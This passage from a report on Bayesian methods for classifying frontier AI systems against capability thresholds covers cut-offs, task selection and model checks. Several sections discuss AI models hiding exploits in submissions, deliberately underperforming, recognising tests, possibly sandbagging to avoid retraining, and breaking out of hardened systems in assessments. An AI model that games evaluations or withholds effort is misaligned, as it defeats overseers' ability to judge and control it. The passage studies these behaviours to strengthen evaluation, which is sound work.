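Each of METR's three treatments therefore matches an assumption about the model's behaviour. The assumption in the second row seems more plausible than the extremes, since a model has more reason to cheat when it is stuck. Evaluators could estimate the figure by closing the loophole and rerunning the same tasks.

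A cheating run may also be evidence for a different sub-skill. A model that hides a working exploit in its submission has shown some ability to write exploits, even if it has shown nothing about the software task. The network can represent this with an arrow from the exploit-writing sub-skill to the cheating. Undetected cheating looks like an ordinary pass, so evaluators have to raise the false-positive rate to allow for it.

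### Wording, and the need for a theory of capability

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every evaluation relies on a theory of capability, usually an unstated one. The theory may be a plain average, a single hidden ability, a set of separate skills, or skills linked in a Bayesian network. All of these theories treat the remaining errors as random and independent. Jo and Wilson consider this reasonable for people but wrong for current AI systems, because small changes such as rewording, formatting, distracting details and earlier conversation can shift a model's performance in a consistent direction.

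They add a term for this to each theory. For a Bayesian network with skills $S$, the result on question $i$ with wording $x_i$ becomes

$$\phi_i=P(\text{pass}\mid S)+s(x_i)+\epsilon_i$$

where $s(x_i)$ is the effect of the wording and $\epsilon_i$ is random error. The skills are identifiable only if the wording effects average zero over the natural ways to phrase a question. A typical benchmark can't meet this condition, because it has one version of each question and the same people or program wrote them all. If their style happens to confuse a model, it does so throughout the test. Jo and Wilson recommend using several versions of each question and treating them as a cluster, much as the network above treats repeated runs.

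One study applied four theories to the results of seven small open models on eight language and reasoning tasks. The plain average and the single-ability theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. The two skill-based theories gave different estimates of social reasoning. In the simpler one, low scores on a film recommendation task could only mean poor social reasoning. The Bayesian network also included world knowledge, which could explain the low scores, so its estimates of social reasoning were much higher. Both analyses used the same answers from the models, and the study had no independent measure of social reasoning to show which estimates were right.

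Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state what a higher score means, how the tasks relate to skills, which sources of variation they hold fixed or average over, and whether other theories would lead to the same conclusions. They don't claim that any one theory is correct. To the objection that benchmarks are engineering tools, useful because they are quick and simple, they reply that such tools still carry assumptions, which cause problems when people reuse the scores to support other claims. Placing a system above or below a capability threshold is such a claim, because it concerns what the system could do outside the test.

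### Weak elicitation

Evaluators may also get worse performance from a system than it is capable of. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger budgets of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Compared with a typical budget, the larger budgets raised scores by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of very hard questions, but by only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On 71 cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

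The surrounding software and prompting also affect scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a software benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that when evaluators don't report how they elicited a capability, their claim about the model is really about a test configuration.

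Weak elicitation mainly changes how much evidence a failure provides. Suppose it halves both pass rates, from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1. A pass still has a likelihood ratio of 4, but a failure now has a ratio of 0.67 instead of 0.25. After three failures on different tasks, the correct combined ratio is 0.30, but evaluators who kept the old rates would calculate 0.016.

More generous testing can also raise the false-positive rate. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9 points when they didn't. Some of the extra passes with feedback could come from trial and error. Evaluators therefore need false-positive rates measured with the same budget, tools and feedback as the test they are scoring.

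### The effort variable and its floor

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, could affect every result at once. The network can represent it with one effort variable that has arrows to all the tasks. Let $w$ be the probability that a system with the sub-skill withholds effort, and assume that it then performs exactly like a system without the sub-skill. If $r$ is the likelihood ratio of the results at full effort, the ratio that allows for withheld effort is

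$$L=(1-w)\,r+w$$

$L$ is at least $w$ because $r$ can't be negative. The hypothetical figures below assume $w=0.1$, a prior of 0.30, the usual rates and a system that fails every task.

| Different tasks failed | Ratio at full effort | Ratio with the effort variable | Posterior at full effort | Posterior with the effort variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.11 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
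| 5 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.0004 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.10 | under 0.000001 | 0.041 |

After about three failed tasks, further failures hardly change the result. Reducing a prior of 0.30 to a posterior of 0.01 requires a likelihood ratio of 0.024, which is impossible unless $w$ is below 0.024. A developer that rules out a level because of failed tests is therefore also claiming that withheld effort is very unlikely, or that the level was already unlikely before the tests.

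The effect on passes is small. With $w=0.1$, one pass has a ratio of 3.7 instead of 4 and is also evidence that the system is trying.

### How probable is withheld effort?

The evidence that models can underperform is stronger than the evidence about how often they do. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to score lower than usual on a knowledge test. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to this instruction. The AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) says that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that a model might underperform because it expects that showing a dangerous ability would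 lead to retraining or withdrawal.

None of this gives a rate of unprompted withholding, so the 0.1 above is only an assumption. Evaluators can report the lowest posterior that each assumed value of $w$ allows. With a prior of 0.30, the lowest posterior is 0.004 if $w$ is 0.01, 0.02 if $w$ is 0.05, and 0.11 if $w$ is 0.3.

Evaluators can also look for signs of withheld effort in the answers. Neuropsychologists use multiple-choice tests to detect patients who exaggerate their symptoms. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score at about chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the person is deliberately avoiding the right ones. But when *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models told to underperform, the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A score that isn't well below chance is therefore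 weak evidence of full effort.

Failing ordinary programming tasks would not help a system hide a dangerous ability, so the network needs a separate effort variable for sensitive tasks, and passes on other tasks should affect it only slightly. If a system known to have ordinary programming skills passed four programming tasks, a network with a single effort variable would lower the probability of withholding from 0.1 to about 0.0004. It would then treat failures on dangerous tasks as almost entirely genuine.

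Only evidence about effort itself lowers the floor. If a check would uncover a hidden ability in 80% of the cases where there is one, and it finds nothing, the floor drops from 0.1 to 0.02, which no number of further failed tasks could achieve. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that some concealment escapes every behavioural test of an unchanged model, but that changing the model, such as by fine-tuning it on a few good demonstrations, can sometimes expose it. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new abilities, so evaluators would have to keep the training too short to create the one they are looking for.

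## Assigning the level and choosing further tasks

Safety frameworks attach safeguards to levels rather than to probabilities. If evaluators report a posterior of 0.20 that a system is above a threshold, the developer still has to decide whether to treat it as above. The network's output doesn't settle this, because the decision also depends on how bad it would be to place the system below a threshold it has crossed (a missed crossing) or above one it hasn't (a false alarm).

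### Deriving a cut-off from the costs

Let $p$ be the posterior probability of a crossing, $C_M$ the cost of a missed crossing and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm, with no cost for a correct classification. Treating the system as below the threshold has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$, and treating it as above has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$. The developer should therefore treat the threshold as crossed when

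$$p\,C_M>(1-p)\,C_F,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}$$

If a missed crossing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is a probability of 1/21, or about 0.048. Among 21 systems that each have this probability, about one has crossed the threshold. Applying the safeguards to all of them causes about 20 false alarms, and applying them to none misses about one crossing, so the two policies are equally bad.

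In the example with two sub-skills, two teams agreed about every task result but had different priors, and their posteriors were 0.69 and 0.20. This constructed table gives the expected losses for both posteriors and for a third, much lower one, with a false alarm counted as a loss of 1.

| Posterior | Cost if treated as below | Cost if treated as crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 13.8 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
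| 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.97 |

Both teams should treat the threshold as crossed, although one of them thinks it probably hasn't been. Their different priors would lead to different decisions only if a missed crossing were between about 0.45 and 4 times as bad as a false alarm.

Developers know some of the consequences of a false alarm. OpenAI's rules call for it to halt further development at its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the extra checks on its Astra model can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

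False alarms do less harm as safeguards improve. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor and considers the new safeguards equally robust. If such a change halved the harm from a false alarm, the cut-off would drop from 0.048 to 0.024.

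The harm from a missed crossing is much harder to estimate, and people will disagree about it. But Stelling and colleagues point out that companies without an explicit risk tolerance set one implicitly through their choice of safeguards. For example, a company that applies safeguards when the probability of a crossing is 0.05 is acting as if a missed crossing were at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

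### The most probable level, a cut-off, or a middle class

The simplest rule is to assign the most probable level. With two levels, this is a cut-off of 0.5, which treats overestimating and underestimating the system's level as equally bad. With more levels, the rule can also place a system below a threshold that it has probably crossed. Suppose that a system has a probability of 0.40 of being below High, 0.35 of being at High and 0.25 of being at Critical. The rule assigns "below High", although the probability that the system has crossed the High threshold is 0.60.

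A cost-based cut-off avoids this problem by considering each threshold separately. But it still forces a choice between full safeguards and none, even when a few more weeks of testing could determine whether the system has reached the threshold. Evaluators can add an "undetermined" class for such cases, which requires temporary safeguards and further testing.

The limits of the middle class also follow from the losses. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, and the temporary measures have a loss of 0.2 if the system hasn't crossed the threshold and 2 if it has, because they leave some risk. If $p$ is the posterior probability that the system has crossed the threshold, the expected loss of the middle class is $0.2(1-p)+2p$. This is lower than the expected loss of either alternative when $p$ is between about 0.011 and 0.29.

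| Posterior | Most probable level | Cut-off at 0.048 | With an undetermined class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| 0.20 | Below | Crossed | Undetermined |
| 0.06 | Below | Crossed | Undetermined |
| 0.005 | Below | Below | Below |

The two teams' actions would now differ less than under the first rule. The middle class works only if it has consequences and a time limit. Otherwise, a developer could leave a system there indefinitely and treat it as if it were below the threshold.

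### When failed tasks can't justify a "below" verdict

A low cut-off is difficult to reach if the system may be withholding effort. The likelihood ratio of the results can't fall below the probability that a system with the ability would hide it. If this probability is 0.15 and the prior is 0.30, the lowest possible posterior odds are

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times 0.15\approx 0.064$$

which is a probability of 0.06. This is above the cut-off of 0.048, so no number of failed tasks permits a "below threshold" verdict.

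The verdict becomes possible under the earlier assumption of 0.10, so it depends on whether the assumed value is above or below about 0.12. A prior under 0.25 would also permit the verdict at an assumed value of 0.15, but evaluators would need independent grounds for lowering the prior.

A check on effort would help more than further tasks. If a check that uncovers 80% of hidden abilities found none, the lowest posterior would drop from 0.06 to about 0.013.

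Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. A model that suspects a test does not necessarily underperform on it, but Anthropic acknowledges that such suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and research into the model's internal workings.

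### How developers decided in 2025 and 2026

Developers have often applied safeguards before they were sure that a model had crossed a threshold. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons that called for them. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold in biology. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, according to the model's system card.

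This resembles using a low probability cut-off, because the companies acted on a possibility they had not confirmed. But none of them stated the probability or how bad each kind of error would be, so outsiders can't tell how low the cut-off was.

OpenAI's decisions about Astra went through three stages in less than a month:

1. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.
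2. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold.
3. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that it did.

The first two stages, with their temporary restrictions and further testing, look much like an undetermined class. OpenAI can't have applied "cannot rule out" literally, since tests almost never reduce a probability to zero. It must have used some unstated standard to separate Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had placed at High rather than Critical.

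The final decision rested on different reasoning. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the solutions in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, the model also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

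OpenAI compared what Astra had done with the written definition of Critical. When a system has done almost exactly what a definition describes, the posterior is close to 1 and any reasonable cut-off gives the same result. The comparison still required some judgement, because the definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems and the published examples are one browser and one operating system.

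In October, OpenAI also placed GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model than Astra, at Critical. It released Terra widely with the protections it had built for Astra, though it still recommended Astra for the most complex coding. OpenAI therefore uses the level to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a Critical rating doesn't by itself prevent a release.

Anthropic's decisions on chemical and biological weapons combine several kinds of reasoning. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) states that it released Claude Opus 5.5 "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", which is again a precaution. For the higher threshold, CB-2, it found that the model falls short. Even so, Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards than the earlier Opus 5, including limits on biology research that could be used for good or harm. These work like the temporary safeguards of a middle class, although Anthropic doesn't describe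 them that way.

Judging whether a model has crossed CB-2 has become harder. In its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic reached the same verdict for Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and, in November, Mythos 5.2.

If the cut-off is low, a model should be treated as having crossed a threshold well before it is likely to have done so. Anthropic may therefore be choosing whichever side of CB-2 is more probable, or it may think that the probability is still tiny or that a false alarm would do a lot of harm. Readers can't tell which from its published reasoning.

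*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. This wording also leaves open whether the probability is below the cut-off of 0.048, since "unlikely" could describe a probability of 0.10, about twice the cut-off.

Anthropic placed two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, below CB-2 by comparing them with Opus 5.5. It estimated that both were well below Opus 5.5 in the relevant abilities, so the verdict on Opus 5.5 applied to them too. It tested Haiku 5.5 with automated tests only. The comparison doesn't require a separate cut-off, because a system that is no better than another at any required sub-skill can't have a higher probability of crossing the threshold.

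An overall comparison is less reliable. Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a biology test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences. Any mistake in judging the stronger model would also carry over to the weaker ones.

### Expert judgement or a computed number

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, and he agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2. But he complains that Anthropic didn't explain how high a score would have had to be to change the verdict.

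The test results for Mythos 5.2 also show why a developer might prefer expert judgement. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the test teams' reports, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often cited barely relevant literature and overestimated how new its ideas were. An expert can recognise that such failures would ruin a real project even if nobody expected them before the test, whereas a network can include only the sub-skills and errors that its designers thought of.

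Defenders of expert judgement can also point out that a posterior looks more exact than it is. One set of results gave 0.20 or 0.69 depending on the prior, and a developer under commercial pressure could choose the prior that gives the answer it wants.

A number that can be computed isn't necessarily a good basis for decisions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A cut-off on perplexity would also differ from a cut-off on the probability that a model has crossed a capability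 threshold, because perplexity doesn't show which sub-skills the model has.

Expert judgement has the same weaknesses as a Bayesian network, but they are harder to see. Experts also have priors, and the outside review of Mythos 5.1 found that the verdict may have depended on fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. A network could show how much the verdict would change if those three shared a mistake. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test gave the model too small a budget, and they criticised the lack of outside assessment of its chemical and biological capabilities.

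Experts can also supply evidence without making the final decision. A biologist can judge whether a plan would work, but has no special expertise in deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed crossing. Whoever is accountable for the decision could set that number before testing starts. Evaluators could then calculate which results would raise the posterior above the cut-off, which would answer Mowshowitz's question in advance.

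OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process that requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and then to release. An internal advisory group and a board committee may examine the decisions. Such a group could overrule the computed result if it published its reasons.

Mowshowitz's disagreement with Anthropic about AI research shows where a stated cut-off would help. He reports METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. The estimate concerns an internal model that he considers fairly close to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic placed below its threshold. If, for illustration, a threshold were set at a factor of 2, the central estimate would be just below it, but the probability that the true speed-up exceeded it would be far higher than 0.048.

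### Choosing the next task

When evaluators can run more tasks, they should choose the ones whose results are most likely to settle the question. Computerised tests do this for students, and SkillEval's adaptive version works similarly for language models. Mislevy and colleagues describe the rule for a test with one hidden proficiency $\theta$: after $k$ answers, choose the next item $j$ to minimise the expected posterior variance,

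$$E_{x_j}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\theta\mid x_1,\dots,x_k,x_j)\big]$$

where $x_j$ is the answer the student might give. The program considers each possible answer, calculates how uncertain $\theta$ would then be, and weights the results by how probable the answers are. Designers can add constraints, for example on the mix of topics.

For a threshold, the hidden variable is whether the system has crossed it, and its variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that it has. In the example with two sub-skills, the posterior probability is 0.69 and the variance is 0.215. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, compares the three kinds of task the evaluators could run next.

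| Next task | Posterior after a pass | Posterior after a fail | Expected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs A | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.215 |
| Needs B | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.147 |
| Needs both | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.136 |

Another A task would be almost useless because the system is already known to have A. The best choice is a task that needs both sub-skills.

On a single ordered scale, the best tasks separate the levels on either side of the threshold. West and colleagues describe two networking questions. A pass on Question B is 2.7 times as probable at Level 4 as at Level 3, but a pass on Question A is only 1.1 times as probable. If all five levels are equally probable at first and the threshold is Level 4, the variance of whether the system is at Level 4 or above starts at 0.24. An answer to Question B is expected to reduce it to 0.14, and an answer to Question A to 0.21.

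Reducing the variance doesn't always help with the decision. In the table above, every possible posterior is far above 0.048, so the developer would treat the threshold as crossed whatever happened on the next task. Three failures in a row on tasks that need both sub-skills, which have a probability of about 0.24, would reduce the posterior to 0.045 and reverse the decision. Evaluators who want to reduce the expected loss from mistakes therefore have to consider several tasks at once.

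### Choosing how often to repeat a task

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, apply the variance rule to repeated runs. They want to know how many prompts in a benchmark a system passes reliably, for example more than 90% of the time. Their method has four steps:

1. Start with a Beta prior for the system's pass rate on each prompt.
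2. Calculate the probability $p_m$ that the pass rate on prompt $m$ exceeds the chosen standard.
3. Run the prompt whose next result should most reduce the total uncertainty, $\sum_m p_m(1-p_m)$.
4. Update that prompt's pass rate and repeat.

On two benchmarks for AI agents, ALFWorld and GAIA, the method needed 43–44% fewer runs on average than running every prompt equally often. On MT-Bench, which compares the answers of two models, it needed over 50% fewer.

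The method gave no advantage on JailbreakBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, when the standard was a refusal rate above 95%. The model refused most prompts nearly every time, so both methods used their runs to check much the same prompts against this strict standard. When the standard was 80% or lower, the method saved 54–84% of the runs.

Repeated runs can also change the conclusion. In a single run, the system appeared to pass 17 of 27 GAIA questions, but after repeated runs, the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was 6.

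The method suits levels that require reliable performance, but it treats prompts as independent, so a result on one prompt provides no evidence about any other. Evaluators would still need a network to decide which sub-skill to test next. They would also need new tasks to test it, because repeated runs of one task soon stop adding evidence about the sub-skill.

### When to stop

Computerised tests usually stop when they reach a set accuracy or a maximum number of items. Macready and Dayton developed procedures for tests that classify students as having mastered a skill or not. These procedures find the best decision rule and the smallest number of items that keeps misclassification acceptably low.

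The table below gives a constructed example of this idea for a threshold with a prior of 0.30 and the 0.048 cut-off. The tasks are independent, with a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, and the system makes a full effort. The missed-crossing rate is the share of systems above the threshold that the rule places below it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of systems below the threshold that the rule places above it.

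| Tasks | "Below" verdict if the system passes | Missed-crossing rate | False-alarm rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0 or 1 | 0.027 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0 to 2 | 0.017 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0 to 4 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

If the evaluators will accept a missed-crossing rate of 0.02 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, they need at least six tasks. Going from six to ten tasks lowers the expected loss by 0.11 times the loss from one false alarm, so the four extra tasks are worthwhile if running them adds less loss than that. These error rates are calculated from assumed pass rates, and measured rates could be worse.

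In the first row, a rule that considered only the next task would stop before giving any tasks. A single failure leaves a posterior of 0.10, which is still above the cut-off, so the first task can't change the decision. Yet ten tasks would reduce the expected loss from 0.70 to 0.06.

A developer might also keep testing until it gets the verdict it wants. With the rates in the table, a "below" verdict requires two more failures than passes. If a developer could add tasks indefinitely, it would eventually get this verdict for every system below the threshold and for 1 in 16 of those above it. That is more than twice the missed-crossing rate of the fixed four-task test.

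The posterior would still be correct. It is 0.026 when failures first outnumber passes by two, and 2.6% of the systems that received the "below" verdict would have crossed the threshold. Kher and colleagues note that Bayesian posteriors remain valid when earlier results determine what to test next, while standard confidence intervals that assume a fixed number of runs do not. The posterior is valid only if the evaluators enter every result. A developer that discarded some of the passes could get a "below" verdict for almost any system.

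## Checking whether the classifications can be trusted

A posterior computed from every result can still be wrong, because the calculation assumes that the network is right. Gelman, Meng and Stern warned in 1996 that a Bayesian analysis can be very misleading when its model is far from plausible. Educational testing has no standard procedure for checking a network. In *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks in Educational Assessment* (2021), Uglanova reviewed 25 studies, sorted their checking methods into seven groups and found few guidelines for choosing among them.

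Evaluators of AI systems could run five checks, starting with the cheapest, which needs no AI system at all.

| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Simulate systems whose level is known | Many simulated systems get the wrong level |
| Compare the network's predictions with real results | Some results are badly predicted, or tasks are linked in ways the network can't explain |
| Change the disputed choices in the network | An equally defensible network gives a different level |
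| Compare a network with a single ability | The simpler network predicts new results just as well |
| Compare the levels with an outside measure | Systems at a higher level do no better on it |

### Simulating systems of known level

The evaluators create simulated systems by drawing their sub-skills at random from the prior. They use the task rates to draw each system's results, then assign a level from those results as they would for a real system. Classification accuracy is the share of systems that are assigned their true level. Classification consistency is the share that would be assigned the same level on two separate but equivalent sets of tasks.

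This table shows the expected results for 1,000 hypothetical systems on a six-task test, with a prior of 0.30 and rates of 0.8 and 0.2. A system counts as below the threshold if it passes two tasks or fewer.

| True level | Assigned above | Assigned below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 295 | 5 | 300 |
| Below | 69 | 631 | 700 |

The accuracy is 926/1,000, or 0.93. But a rule that placed every system below the threshold would have an accuracy of 0.70 and miss all 300 crossings. Some of the studies in Uglanova's review therefore use measures that allow for easy successes. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance, which is 0.554 here:

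$$\kappa=\frac{0.926-0.554}{1-0.554}\approx 0.83$$

Goodman and Kruskal's lambda is the proportional reduction in errors from knowing the assigned level. Always guessing "below" would produce 300 errors, and following the test would produce 74, so lambda is 0.75. Both measures weight each of the 5 missed crossings the same as each of the 69 false alarms, so evaluators should also publish the full table.

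Consistency is the probability that a system gets the same verdict twice. It is $0.983^2+0.017^2=0.97$ for a system above the threshold, 0.82 for one below it, and 0.87 overall. A perfectly consistent test can still be very inaccurate. If a faulty script accepted every answer, all the systems would be classified as above the threshold both times, and the accuracy would be 0.30.

If accuracy is poor in a simulation, the evaluators need more tasks or better ones. Good accuracy shows only that the method works if its assumptions hold, because the simulation uses the same probabilities to generate the results and to score them. The recovery tests by Prunty and colleagues had this limitation too.

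Evaluators can learn more by generating results under one set of assumptions and scoring them under another. If systems above the threshold actually pass only half of these tasks, the six-task rule misses 34% of those systems instead of 1.7%.

### Predicting each task from the others

Evaluators can test the network's assumptions by hiding one of a system's task results, predicting it from the other results and checking whether the prediction was right. This test is indirect because they can't compare the network's estimates with the system's true sub-skills.

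In *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, a conference paper from 2000, Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2013) tested how well predicting each result from the others exposes mistakes in a network. They invented a network for assessing family doctors, with four hidden abilities and five simulated patients, each of whom could get worse, stay the same, improve or recover. They generated results for 1,000 imaginary doctors, planted one error at a time in the network, and predicted each patient's outcome from those of the other four.

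They measured the predictions in several ways. Weaver's Surprise Index is the simplest. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and outcome $i$ occurs, the index is

$$\frac{p_1^2+p_2^2+\dots+p_n^2}{p_i}$$

Weaver's surprise index gives a higher score to a result that is more surprising under the network's predictions. If a network gives a pass a probability of 0.9, a pass scores 0.91 and a fail scores 8.2. If ten outcomes are equally likely, each scores 1, because an outcome can be rare without being surprising. The Ranked Probability Score also considers how far the predicted outcome was from the real one, so it suits ordered outcomes.

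To learn what scores to expect from a correct network, the researchers also simulated results from each network they were testing. They counted an error as detected if the scores for the doctors' results fell outside the middle 95% of the scores for the simulated results. The table gives the smallest sample in which the Ranked Probability Score detected each error.

| Planted error | Score for all patients together | Score for at least one patient |
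|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | 100 | 100 |
| Unnecessary ability | Not detected | 100 |
| Missing strong link between an ability and a patient | 100 | 100 |
| Unnecessary strong link | 500 | 250 |
| Missing weak link | Not detected | 100 |
| Unnecessary weak link | Not detected | Not detected |
| Too few states for an ability | Not detected | 500 |
| Too many states for an ability | Not detected | Not detected |
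| Wrong probabilities for an ability | Not detected | 500 |

With 50 doctors, none of the three measures the paper reports in detail detected any of these errors. Evaluators with five frontier models therefore can't rely on this check. They could run it on thousands of older models, but it would miss a sub-skill that matters only for stronger systems.

The scores were also an imperfect guide to where the error was. When the network left out the ability to plan treatment, the predictions for Patient 5 were the first to go wrong. The cases of Patients 3 and 4 also required that ability, but their scores stayed normal. The score for Patient 1, whose case didn't require it, became abnormal in larger samples.

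Williamson and colleagues tested only one invented network, and they caution that the results may differ for other networks. Uglanova's review cites a 2014 study by Crawford in which the Ranked Probability Score detected no errors.

### Links between tasks and unusual systems

A network can predict every task's pass rate correctly and still miss a link between two tasks. Sinharay (2006), in *Model Diagnostics for Bayesian Networks*, looked for such links with posterior predictive checking, the method that Gelman and colleagues had described:

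1. Draw a plausible set of probabilities for the network from the posterior.
2. Use them to simulate a complete new set of results.
3. Measure the link between two tasks in the simulated results and in the real ones.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the simulated link is at least as strong as the real one.

In a constructed example, 200 systems attempt two tasks that test the same sub-skill. Half of the systems have the sub-skill, and the pass rate on each task is 0.8 for systems that have it and 0.2 for those that don't. The odds ratio in the last column is the product of the two counts of matching results (both tasks passed or both failed) divided by the product of the other two counts.

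| | Pass both | Pass first only | Pass second only | Fail both | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's prediction | 68 | 32 | 32 | 68 | 4.5 |
| Real results | 84 | 16 | 16 | 84 | 28 |

Each task has a pass rate of 50% in both rows, so checking the tasks separately would find nothing wrong. But the two results match for 168 systems, while the network predicts about 136 matches. Chance would almost never produce such a large difference. The tasks might share a scoring bug or need a sub-skill that isn't in the network. With only 20 systems, chance alone would produce at least 16 matches, a similar proportion, about 18% of the time.

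Uglanova describes a test of computer networking in which such checks found linked results and showed that experts needed to revise the scoring structure. Levy and Mislevy used the method to test whether one skill was a strict prerequisite for another. They counted the students who did well on the second skill but badly on the first, and compared this number with the network's prediction. The method tends to miss errors rather than raise false alarms, so passing it is weak evidence that a network is right.

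Evaluators can also look for individual systems whose results don't fit the network. Uglanova found little research on this, though it may matter more for AI than for education because each frontier model is judged individually. In the constructed network for automated AI research, which has sub-skill A (building software) and sub-skill B (designing experiments), a system could fail all four A tasks but pass all three tasks that need both sub-skills. The network gives this outcome a probability of about 1 in 3,700, the lowest of the 20 possible combinations of scores on these two sets of tasks.

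Bayes' rule still gives a posterior of 0.23 for a crossing, because it compares only the explanations in the network. The network may omit a more likely explanation. The software for the A tasks may have failed, or the system may have found a way to solve the combined tasks without A. The evaluators should read the records of those runs before they assign a level.

Evaluators can make the same comparison between groups. Sinharay suggests a statistic for finding test items that are easier for one group of students than for another with the same skills. Evaluators could use it to find tasks that favour one developer's models, perhaps because the solutions were in those models' training data.

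### Changing the disputed choices

Some errors in a network barely affect its predictions of task results, so comparing those predictions with real results can't reveal these errors. Evaluators can rerun the calculation with other plausible networks to see whether such an error would change the assigned capability level.

Suppose another system passes 3 of 4 A tasks, 1 of 3 B tasks and none of the 3 combined tasks. The table is a constructed example that uses the same priors and rates as before and the cut-off of 0.048.

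| Change to the network | Posterior | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | Below |
| The combined tasks don't need A | 0.005 | Below |
| The combined tasks also need an unlisted sub-skill, which half of all systems have | 0.11 | Crossed |
| Systems with only one of A and B pass 40% of the combined tasks, not 10% | 0.016 | Below |
| 90% of systems with A also have B, not 50% | 0.039 | Below |
| The previous two changes together | 0.09 | Crossed |

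Removing a requirement from the Q-matrix makes almost no difference here, but adding a missing one makes a crossing about 20 times as probable. In the original network, failing all three combined tasks is strong evidence against a crossing, with a likelihood ratio of 0.02. If those tasks also require an unlisted sub-skill, a system with A and B may have failed because it lacks that sub-skill, and the ratio rises to 0.51.

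The last three rows show why changing one choice at a time isn't enough. Making the rule more compensatory or raising the prior for B alone leaves the verdict at "below", but doing both reverses it.

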